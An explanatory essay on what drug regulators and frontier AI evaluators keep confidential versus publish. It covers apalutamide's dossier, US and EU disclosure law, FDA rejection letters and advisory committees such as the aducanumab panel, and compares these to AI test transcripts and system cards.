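# Confidential regulatory dossiers and public summaries, from drug approval to AI oversight

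## What a drug dossier and a frontier AI evaluation contain

Before a company may sell a new medicine, it has to convince a regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. It submits its evidence in a dossier, which contains manufacturing details, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trial results, often down to the records of individual patients. The regulator reads the dossier, questions the company and decides whether to approve the medicine. The public sees the decision, the instructions for use and usually a summary of the reasoning. Most of the dossier stays in the company's and the regulator's files.

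Governments are now building a similar system for the most capable AI models. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a report at release and give some further material to public authorities in confidence. Both fields raise the question of what the public can know if a regulator sees everything and the public sees a summary. Even if the summary is honest, readers may have no way to check it. How much they can check depends on which documents exist, who wrote them and who holds a copy.

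### One medicine, from trial to label

The prostate cancer drug apalutamide, which Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen sells as Erleada, is a convenient example because an unusual number of its documents are public. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered to post parts of the trial reports for up to nine new drugs if their makers agreed. Only Janssen volunteered, as Undark reported in *Canada Opens the Door to Public Scrutiny of Clinical Drug Trials*.

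Apalutamide is for men whose prostate cancer keeps advancing although treatment has cut their testosterone to very low levels, and whose scans do not yet show distant tumours. The main evidence came from one trial, SPARTAN, in which 806 men took the drug and 401 took a placebo, and neither the men nor their doctors knew which. Half of the men on apalutamide were alive without distant metastases after 40.5 months, compared with 16.2 months on placebo, according to the review article *Novel Treatment Strategy Using Second-Generation Androgen Receptor Inhibitors*. Much of the clinical part of the dossier documents how those two figures were obtained.

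The first document is the trial protocol, which sets out which patients may join, what they take, and what the doctors measure and when. The company, the participating hospitals, the ethics committees that approve the trial and the regulators all hold it. Regulators can advise the company before a trial enrols patients. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP assessment report Erleada* (2018) lists ten rounds of scientific advice to the company between 2012 and 2017, the first 15 months before the SPARTAN trial enrolled anyone.

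A protocol lets a reviewer check whether a trial was run as planned. The SPARTAN trial's protocol required doctors to rate each patient's general fitness on a specific scale at every visit. Staff at a San Francisco hospital switched to a different scale after the first treatment cycle for all 13 of their patients. FDA inspectors found this by comparing the hospital's records with the protocol. Their finding appears in the FDA's *Other Review(s)*, a collection of staff reviews that the agency published after approval.

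Along with the protocol, the company writes a statistical analysis plan, which specifies the main outcome, when the statisticians will analyse it, and how they will handle missing data. In SPARTAN, the planned main analysis came once the trial had recorded 378 deaths or distant metastases. The company and the regulators hold this plan. A reader without it cannot tell whether 40.5 months is the result of the analysis the company planned in advance or the most favourable of several results.

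While the trial runs, hospital staff copy details from each man's medical record onto standard forms, which are entered into the company's database. The database holds the patient-level data, the records of each participant from which statisticians calculate the results. The hospital keeps the original medical record, the company owns the database, and the regulator receives what the company submits. These versions do not always agree. Before an FDA inspection at a clinic in Portland, Oregon, staff reviewed their notes and found five adverse events (unwanted medical occurrences during the trial) that were missing from the database. Four were mild or moderate, and one, a worsening of high blood pressure in a man on placebo, was severe. The company added all five about six months after it had locked the database for analysis.

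Five events could hardly change the main result of a trial with 1,207 patients. But the FDA's inspectors visited only three clinics, with a total of 49 patients, and European inspectors visited two. For most of the men, the regulators had to rely on the company's own checks that the records were copied correctly. Saying that the regulator sees everything is therefore a simplification.

The company uses the database to write the clinical study report, a detailed account of one trial's methods, analyses and results. The layout follows an international guideline, which the FDA issued as *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). Summary tables go in the main text and fuller tables in a section after it. Appendices contain the protocol, the statistical documentation and data listings for individual patients. Under the guideline, the report should include enough individual data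 and detail on methods for an authority to repeat the critical analyses, though only the United States requests complete listings for every patient. The company must also describe any changes to the conduct of the study or the planned analyses, and a careful reader would check these for problems.

Citeline's *Erleada Clinical Study Report Is First Release In Drug Review Transparency Pilot* gives the length of SPARTAN's posted report as 1,062 pages. The company and the regulators hold the complete version. When the pilot began, the FDA (2018) told companies that it would post the body of the report, the protocol with its amendments and the statistical analysis plan, but would hold back the full patient listings and the narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to individual patients who came to harm. The posted documents were still online in May 2025, according to the company's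 page, J&J Innovative Medicine's *ERLEADA*. An outsider can use them to follow how the company got from data on 1,207 men to the figure of 40.5 months, but cannot redo the calculation.

A dossier may contain many study reports, and the company condenses them twice. Regulators in many countries accept the same filing format, whose numbering appears in Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019). Study reports go in module 5.3, clinical summaries that bring together the results go in module 2.7, and the clinical overview, in which the company argues its case, goes in module 2.5. In its overview for apalutamide, Janssen stressed that men whose level of PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer, doubles within ten months face the highest risk of metastasis. The SPARTAN trial enrolled such men. Janssen's point is public because the Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration,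 repeated it in its *Australian Public Assessment Report for Apalutamide* (2019). Janssen also told the Australian regulator that it had sent the same data package to Canada, the European Union and the United States, apart from minor administrative differences. Several regulators therefore held much the same dossier, and each published its own selection from it.

The company has written nearly everything up to this point, and the regulator's review is the first full account of the evidence by somebody else. Reviewers sometimes only read the evidence and ask questions about it, and sometimes redo the calculations. FDA staff ran their own analysis of data from a separate study of 45 patients to see whether apalutamide slows the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. The largest average delay they found was 12.4 milliseconds, the same as the company's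 figure. The public can read both results in the FDA's published review, which is some reassurance, but has to trust that the FDA's analysis was sound.

In Europe, two lead assessors each wrote a report for the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines. The committee sent Janssen a list of questions in June 2018 and a second list in September, and gave a favourable opinion on 15 November. It had earlier refused to speed up the procedure, partly because the data on overall survival were immature and partly because the drug had shown no benefit for quality of life. The agency describes all this in its 139-page public assessment, a regulator's published account of its review and the reasons for its decision. The assessment is still the regulator's reading of the evidence. Peter Doshi, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the same complaint to Undark about the FDA's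 reviews, saying that without the study report he could not examine the underlying data and form his own view.

The decision itself is public. The FDA approved apalutamide on 14 February 2018, four months after receiving the application, and the Australian regulator approved it in July. The EU authorised it on 14 January 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Erleada* page.

An approved medicine has a label, the official text on what it is for, how to take it and what can go wrong. The company drafts the label, and the regulator has to agree to it, including the wording on the packaging. In January 2018 FDA staff wanted the sample packs to read "60 mg per tablet", so that nobody would think the whole card contained 60 mg. Janssen objected that the extra words were clutter, but the FDA insisted and Janssen changed the packs.

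A drug's dossier and label can both change after approval. The SPARTAN results in the first application were interim, so the FDA arranged for Janssen to submit the final report, with analyses and datasets, by June 2023. The final analysis put median survival at 73.9 months on apalutamide and 59.9 on placebo, according to the review article *Treatment of nonmetastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*. In its *Supplement Approval* letter, the FDA also granted Janssen's January 2026 request for a label warning that the drug can interfere with a blood test for the heart medicine digoxin.

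### From test task to system card

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. An evaluation tests what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Evaluations also produce written records, but unlike clinical study reports, these records have no format set by an international guideline.

A test of hacking ability, for example, begins with a set of tasks. One task might give the model access to a flawed program on an isolated computer and instruct it to break in and fetch a hidden file. The developer may write the tasks, commission them from a specialist organisation or use a public collection. Owners of unpublished tasks have a reason to keep them secret, since a model trained on the answers could score well without having the skill.

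The next part is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The testers choose the instructions, the software tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. They may also test a version without the training that makes the released model refuse dangerous requests. These choices can determine the result. A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its twentieth, and a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the test was poorly set up. The testers hold the exact settings, and published reports describe them in varying detail.

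Every attempt produces a transcript of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what they returned. One evaluation can yield thousands of transcripts, which normally stay with whoever ran the test. Scoring turns them into numbers. For the hacking task, a short program can check whether the model fetched the file. For a long answer about laboratory methods, a human expert or another AI model has to grade it against a marking guide. The scorers must also decide how to treat refusals, crashes and cheating, since counting a refusal as a failure makes the model look less able than it is.

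The developer's staff then write an internal risk assessment. They consider the scores alongside other evidence, such as expert opinion and tests of the safeguards, and judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, often one the company set itself. Managers use the assessment to decide whether to release the model. At release, the developer publishes a system card, its report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some run to hundreds of pages, but the developer largely chooses what goes in.

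A government may receive more information than the public does. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice give a risk report called the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), tests some models itself, so it has its own transcripts of those tests.

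The table sets each document in the drug chain beside its nearest counterpart for a frontier model.

| Stage | Medicine | Who holds it | Frontier model | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Protocol, statistical analysis plan | Company and regulators; hospitals have the protocol | Test tasks, elicitation settings, scoring rules | Developer or outside tester |
| Raw records | Patient-level data | Company; regulators in whole or part; originals at hospitals | Transcripts and individual scores | Whoever ran the test |
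| Detailed account | Clinical study report | Company and regulators; sometimes the public, in part | Internal write-up of the test | Developer or outside tester |
| Company's case | Clinical summaries and overview | Company and regulators | Internal risk assessment; Model Report | Developer; the AI Office has the Model Report |
| Official review | Regulator's review | Regulator; the public gets an edited version | Findings of government testers, if any | Government body, usually also the developer |
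| Outcome | Decision and label | Everyone | Release and system card | Everyone |

### Why the papers stay closed

Companies and regulators usually give three reasons for withholding these documents. The most familiar is trade secrecy, because a manufacturing process or a training method loses much of its value once a rival can read it. Regulators may also withhold commercially confidential information, a wider category that covers information whose release would harm the owner's business. The FDA removed four pages of draft labelling from its published Erleada reviews on these grounds.

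Patient records are kept confidential to protect privacy, since age, illness and treatment dates can identify patients even without their names. Health Canada leaves all individual patient records out of its public releases because, it says, anonymizing them takes considerable resources and destroys much of their research value.

The last reason is that the information itself can be dangerous. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily is strong evidence about the model, but it also contains instructions that a reader could misuse.

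## What drug and device regulators publish and what the law keeps secret

When the FDA approves a novel drug, federal law requires the agency to publish an approval package within 30 days, as TechTarget reported. The package contains the approval letter, the label and FDA staff's reviews of the evidence. It also contains minutes of the agency's meetings with the company, which the FDA releases nowhere else, according to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025), a study for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest. The package normally omits the company's own study reports. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, conceded in 2018 that outsiders can struggle to extract the detailed clinical evidence from these packages.

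The European Medicines Agency publishes a European public assessment report, in which its committee on human medicines explains its opinion. The agency first deletes commercially confidential information. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a study of failed European applications, describes these reports as a redacted and edited version of the committee's deliberations. An FDA package has traditionally shown the separate views of reviewers such as the statistician and the toxicologist, whereas a European report mostly gives the committee's final view.

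Trial registries are a separate source, filled in by the organisation responsible for the trial. In the United States, many companies and researchers must enter their results on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing a trial. An entry has tables of participants, outcomes and adverse events, but no regulator's opinion of them. Results are often late or never submitted. About 60% of the trials that the law covers miss the deadline, according to research cited in *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*. For drugs approved in 2017, 41% of completed trials had registry results, according to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*. In March 2026 the FDA sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers messages about the duty to report.

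### Devices

Regulators publish less about medical devices than about drugs. In the United States, the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need full approval. When the FDA approves one, it publishes a summary of safety and effectiveness data, which describes the device, the laboratory tests, the clinical studies and the grounds for approval.

Far more devices reach the market through a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. It either writes a 510(k) summary, which compares the two devices, outlines the tests, and is posted by the FDA, or promises to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. Either way, the public relies mainly on the company's description. If the FDA turns down a device that needs full approval,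 it sends the company a "not approvable" letter but does not publish it, as Ulrich and Lurie point out.

In the EU, devices are approved by notified bodies rather than a central agency. National authorities designate these bodies, most of them private companies, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer picks a notified body, which examines the technical file and issues a certificate. For implants and devices in the highest risk class, the manufacturer must also write a summary of safety and clinical performance, with a section for patients where relevant. The notified body validates the summary and uploads it to Eudamed, the EU's device database. A patient with an artificial hip can therefore read the manufacturer's account of the evidence, but the notified body's assessment reports mostly stay with the manufacturer and the authorities. For certain high-risk devices, an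 EU expert panel may also publish an opinion.

### How US law decides what stays secret

On 10 October 2025 the FDA sent AstraZeneca a complete response letter, which explains why the agency will not approve an application in its current form. AstraZeneca had applied to sell its lupus drug Saphnelo as an injection under the skin. The FDA objected that the company had made errors in the trial data and had sent a "corrected" dataset late in the review, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca's Saphnelo data* (2026). AstraZeneca did not disclose the letter until 3 February 2026. The FDA has since put it in a public database, although several laws restrict the release of such letters.

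The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. Offenders lose their jobs and face up to a year in prison. Doshi reported in *FDA to begin releasing clinical study reports in pilot programme* that the FDA has historically argued that laws like this one prohibit it from releasing trial data. An official therefore needs legal authority to post any confidential details in the AstraZeneca letter.

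The Freedom of Information Act can supply that authority, since it gives anyone a right to request federal records. But its exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. In 1983 a federal appeals court, in a case against the FDA, limited trade secrets to things like formulas and processes for making a product. Manufacturing details in a rejection letter would therefore count as trade secrets. Trial results usually would not, but unpublished ones would probably count as confidential commercial information. The FDA's own criticisms did not come from the company, so the exemption does not cover them unless they reveal what the company submitted. The complaint about the corrected dataset is hard to classify because it is the agency's judgement but also discloses a fact about AstraZeneca's application.

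In 1977 a government panel on drug regulation urged Congress to declare that scientific data about new drugs belong in the public domain. Ulrich and Lurie write that a 1978 bill took up many of the panel's recommendations but failed to pass.

The FDA's own rules on application files are stricter still. They bar the agency from disclosing an unapproved application's existence or any of its data, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) explains. If the company has announced the application, the FDA may acknowledge it, but the data generally stay confidential. The main exception lets the commissioner release selected summaries, such as for an advisory committee meeting. After approval, summaries of the safety and effectiveness data become available. Fuller data can become available in a few situations, such as when a company abandons its application.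 Manufacturing methods stay secret throughout.

On a plain reading, these rules would have kept the AstraZeneca letter confidential. They also limit what the FDA can do when a company misleads people about a pending drug. To Ulrich and Lurie's knowledge, the agency has never corrected a company's misrepresentation of data during a review, because it believes that doing so would confirm that an application exists.

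The Supreme Court made it easier to withhold records under exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in from the food stamp programme. For decades, courts had generally required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The Court dropped that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required that release cause genuine harm.

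Drug companies can usually meet this test. They keep their unpublished trial data private, and the FDA's rules on application files give them good grounds to say they received an assurance. The figures in the AstraZeneca letter would probably have qualified, at least until the company or the FDA made them public.

A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is arguably such a law, and if it covers everything that exemption 4 covers, the harm requirement has no effect on business information. Some courts have rejected that argument and asked for evidence of harm to the submitting company's commercial interests.

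Delays also limit public access to records. The FDA received nearly 12,000 requests under the Freedom of Information Act in the 2024 fiscal year. According to Ulrich and Lurie, it completed 82% of the simple requests within 20 working days but only 30% of the complex ones, and it ended the year with 3,967 unresolved requests and appeals. Staff cuts in April 2025 led the agency to miss several court-ordered deadlines for producing documents.

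### The European test

The EU's general rule on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and residents, and companies registered there, a right of access to documents held by EU institutions and the European Medicines Agency. The agency must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU courts require the risk of harm to be reasonably foreseeable. If only part of a document is sensitive, the agency must release the rest. While a decision is pending, the agency may also refuse access if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, with the same exception for an overriding public interest.

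If a company has always kept a table of side effects private, US and European law would treat the table differently. Under *Argus Leader*, that secrecy does much to make the table confidential, and exemption 4 has no exception for the public interest. In Europe, somebody has to show what harm releasing the table would cause, and patients' interest in reading it could in principle outweigh that harm. But the requester has to make a specific case for the public interest, and general appeals to transparency rarely succeed. The agency has given access to clinical study reports since 2010, as Doshi notes. However, the regulation creates no right to the files of notified bodies, because these are not EU institutions.

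### One review or many

The FDA has also changed how it writes its reviews. It used to publish a separate review from each discipline, or a joint document with a section from each. In June 2019 it proposed replacing these with one integrated review from the whole team. According to Brennan (2019), in *FDA Plots Shift Away From CSR Pilot to Forge New Transparency*, the agency had obtained only one clinical study report, Janssen's, from its 2018 pilot and was considering whether to focus on the new format instead.

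In *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration*, Herder, Morten and Doshi (2020) objected that the change would lose information researchers depend on. The older reviews typically contained details of trial protocols, full lists of outcomes, the FDA's analyses next to the company's, and each reviewer's opinion on whether to approve the drug. Two of the three had organised a protest to the FDA that 54 academics and researchers signed.

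Their legal argument concerned a law Congress passed in 2007 after safety failures with painkillers such as Vioxx. It requires the FDA to publish a summary of every discipline's conclusions, including disagreements and how the team resolved them. It also forbids managers to alter a reviewer's finished scientific review. But the FDA has to publish only the documents it generates. When it first used the new format, for the HIV drug Dovato in 2019, its scientists wrote no individual reviews, so there were none to publish.

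The FDA says its review format still leaves room for dissent. Under the format set out in its *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2024), the executive summary describes differences of scientific opinion, the main assessment includes dissenting interpretations of the data, and an appendix holds separate reviews by anyone who disagrees with significant parts of the text or with the final decision. A reviewer who still disagrees at the end can therefore put that disagreement on record. But a statistician who doubts the main result for months and is then persuaded would not need to file a separate review, and readers would depend on the team to mention the doubt. FDA Law Blog's *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review* also points out that readers cannot know what the team left out, such as the reasoning behind a conclusion it adopted. The FDA has largely answered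 the charge that it suppresses open dissent, but it is harder to rule out that the reviews lose detail.

### Rejected drugs

The FDA produces an approval package only for drugs it approves. For decades, a company whose application failed could decide what to tell the public. In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters, but industry replied that this would be illegal because the letters contained confidential information. Gottlieb later considered releasing some of them and decided against it. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he said after leaving office that the obstacle had been the staff time needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections.

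FDA researchers could compare the letters with the companies' press releases. A team under Peter Lurie, then an FDA official and now a co-author of the transparency study above, did this for 61 letters from 2008 to 2013. The letters contained 687 separate statements of what was wrong, and the press releases included 93 of them, or 14%, according to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015). Companies mentioned the need for further trials more often, in 19 of 32 cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

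The 14% is the share of the FDA's objections that reached the public, so it does not mean that 86% of what the companies announced was false. Some of the undisclosed objections may have been minor, but leaving out deaths is harder to excuse. Doshi (2015) noted in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company released the letter itself.

A similar FDA study covered refuse-to-file letters, which the agency sends when an application is too deficient to review. Companies disclosed 16% of 103 letters and 5% of the reasons in them, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. The researchers counted even a general or partial mention as disclosure.

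European practice shows that a regulator can explain a refusal in public. Craven (2026) reported in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* that the European Medicines Agency usually publishes an assessment report or a question-and-answer document when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws its application. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* found 285 such assessment reports up to April 2024, 57 of which mentioned an inspection of how a trial was run. A few refusals and withdrawals still have no public assessment.

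The FDA changed course under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025. On 10 July that year it published more than 200 letters. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that all of them concerned products the FDA later approved, and that most were already in approval packages. The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It would redact trade secrets, commercially confidential information and personal details, but not companies' names. The FDA had previously said it would need to change its regulations first, but it had not done so, and Ulrich and Lurie call the legal basis for the releases unclear.

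In April 2026 an unnamed drug company exploited that weakness by petitioning the FDA to stop publishing the rejection letters. It called publication unlawful and asked the agency at least to warn companies beforehand and give them ten days to object, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters* reported that the agency paused the releases, posted 14 more letters on 10 July and then confirmed that the pause was over. Some supporters of publication also favour advance notice. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, told Craven that companies could propose specific redactions and justify each one, as they do in Europe, and the regulator would make the final decision.

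In October 2026 the FDA restated its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing the Lurie study in support. By 12 November it appeared to have paused the disclosures again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Craven reported that the FDA has asked for explicit statutory authority to publish the letters and plans a formal rule. Either could remove the legal doubt.

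## What FDA advisory committee papers reveal before a decision

Approval packages and rejection letters become public only after the FDA has decided. For a small number of drugs, outsiders can follow part of the argument earlier, because the agency holds a public meeting to get advice from an advisory committee. This is a panel of outside doctors and scientists that usually also includes patient or consumer representatives. Before the meeting, the company and the FDA publish briefing documents that present the evidence and their interpretations of it.

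The FDA does not have to consult a committee and usually doesn't. It consults one mainly for important new types of medicine and for difficult decisions, such as when patients badly want a drug that may do little for them, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told the outlet that the FDA often asks committees to help settle disagreements among its staff. A summary written afterwards could omit more disagreement in these cases than in others.

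### From invitation to vote

The FDA's guidance to companies, *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), gives the timetable. About 55 business days before a meeting, the FDA tells the company that a committee will discuss its product. The company then writes a briefing document that summarises its studies and argues its case. It can submit this document 22 business days before the meeting if it is willing to publish everything, but if it wants to keep parts secret, it must submit full and redacted versions 42 business days before and justify each deletion in detail. FDA staff write their own document, which the company may check for confidential information. If the company loses an argument over redactions, it can go to court, and the FDA may then postpone the meeting.

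The FDA aims to post both documents at least two full business days before the meeting, which leaves outsiders little time to prepare comments. The public versions normally include summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols and statistical analyses. They leave out manufacturing details and raw clinical data, such as complete listings for individual patients. Committee members receive the unredacted documents but may not discuss the confidential parts in open session.

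Some of these summaries would be confidential at an earlier stage. The FDA releases them under the advisory committee exception in its rules on application files, unless the company shows that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The guidance took that test from case law that predates *Argus Leader*. The FDA also reserves the right to post a correction if a company's briefing document is misleading, although it has avoided correcting companies' public claims about pending drugs.

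At the meeting, which the public can usually watch online, the company and FDA staff present their analyses and the members question both. Patients, doctors and others may speak in an open hearing. The members then discuss questions the FDA has written and usually vote on some of them, though the votes are only advisory.

### Aducanumab

In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on placebo in EMERGE, but not in ENGAGE.

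For this meeting, the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) called this unprecedented and complained that the close collaboration had compromised the independence of senior FDA staff and clinical reviewers. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the document described EMERGE as persuasive despite the failure of ENGAGE. The document suggested that ENGAGE might have failed because people whose disease worsens unusually fast were unevenly spread between its treatment groups, or because changes to the dosing rules affected the two trials differently.

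The FDA's statistical reviewers disagreed. One of them, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The dispute was largely about whether ENGAGE was evidence against the drug or a trial that had gone wrong. Both explanations for its failure came after the results were known. Researchers can often find a reason for a trial's failure, and they seldom search as hard for an explanation when a trial succeeds.

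The committee sided with the statisticians. The first three votes in the table come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), and the fourth comes from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. PRIME was a smaller, earlier study.

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
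| Does EMERGE, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen shown that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members of the aducanumab panel accused the FDA of presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020).

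On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid, while the company runs a further trial. Billy Dunn, a senior FDA official, informed the committee's chair the same day in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021). The committee had voted on whether aducanumab changed the biology of the disease, but none of its four questions covered whether clearing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

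Seven months before the approval, the papers showed the public that the FDA's own statisticians thought the evidence was too weak. The papers could not prevent the approval, which congressional staff later investigated.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes, but aducanumab was an exception. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with them, or 88%. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time from 2008 to 2015.

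The two studies seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that when the FDA departed from its committees' advice, it was usually stricter, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a favourable vote and 20 of the 60 that received an unfavourable one.

Much of the difference comes from how long after each vote the researchers tracked the FDA's actions. Zhang's team counted only actions within a year. When Daval's team did the same, the FDA had followed 85% of favourable votes and 88% of unfavourable ones. Approvals after an unfavourable vote typically came almost two years later. By then there may often have been new evidence, so many of these approvals may not have overruled the committee on the evidence it saw. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look again, and only eight meetings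 in the 12 years repeated an earlier vote.

High agreement between advisers' votes and FDA decisions does not show that the votes influence the agency. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the FDA or may only predict what it was going to do. The agency may also arrange a meeting to get the answer it wants.

Most new drugs now skip advisory committee review. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and two colleagues found that the share of each year's approved drugs that the FDA had first sent to a committee fell from 59% at the start of the 2010s to 6% in 2021, as Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*.

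### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). In April 2025 the health department dismissed most of the staff who organised them. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (BioSpace, 2026).

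The FDA also followed its committees less often in 2025. It went against three of seven votes, compared with 16% of votes in the previous five years, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). Seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

Tidmarsh told KFF Health News that the meetings were redundant now that the FDA published its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who had studied those letters, replied that they explain decisions the agency has already made, while it holds meetings to get advice before deciding. Lurie has the better argument. The FDA also sends no rejection letter for a drug it approves at the first attempt, such as aducanumab.

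Tidmarsh's other complaint, that meetings take a lot of work, is harder to dismiss. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence it had spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting that the FDA then cancelled. In March 2026 an anonymous FDA official complained that committees were slow and costly and that their members "do not do their homework". Yet several companies have publicly asked for meetings. Former commissioner Robert Califf had wanted fewer votes but still thought it extremely useful for FDA staff to hear from other experts before deciding.

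Critics also often object to conflicts of interest. The FDA has granted waivers to some committee members who had financial ties to the companies whose products they judged. In April 2025 Makary restricted the appointment of drug company employees as members, though they may still attend meetings. Kristina Capiak, a consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA may have lost specialised expertise as a result.

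Limiting company employees on committees does not remove other kinds of bias. In July 2026 a committee considered peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its members included people who promote peptides, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence, Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Agency officials also told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, a task that career staff used to handle.

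A public meeting at least makes such problems visible. Makary also held less formal "expert panels", whose members he largely chose. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, attended one on hormone therapy in July 2025. She told KFF Health News that the public had no chance to review the discussion materials or comment on them.

Two meetings in July 2026 showed how much the papers can add. The first concerned deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The FDA had cancelled a meeting about the therapy in 2025 and then rejected it. Capricor returned with a new trial that it said had met its main goals. But *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) reports that the company had changed the main outcome measure and other parts of its analysis after the last patient visit. When FDA staff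 reran the analysis under an earlier version of the plan, the result was no longer statistically significant. Capricor replied that it had sent the FDA its revised plans and that the agency had not objected at the time. The committee voted 9 to 3 that the company had not proved its case.

Outsiders could follow that dispute because the FDA explained in its briefing document which plan it had used and why. In November 2026 the FDA rejected deramiocel again and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026). Outsiders were less able to judge that accusation, because they would probably need the raw data that public briefing documents leave out.

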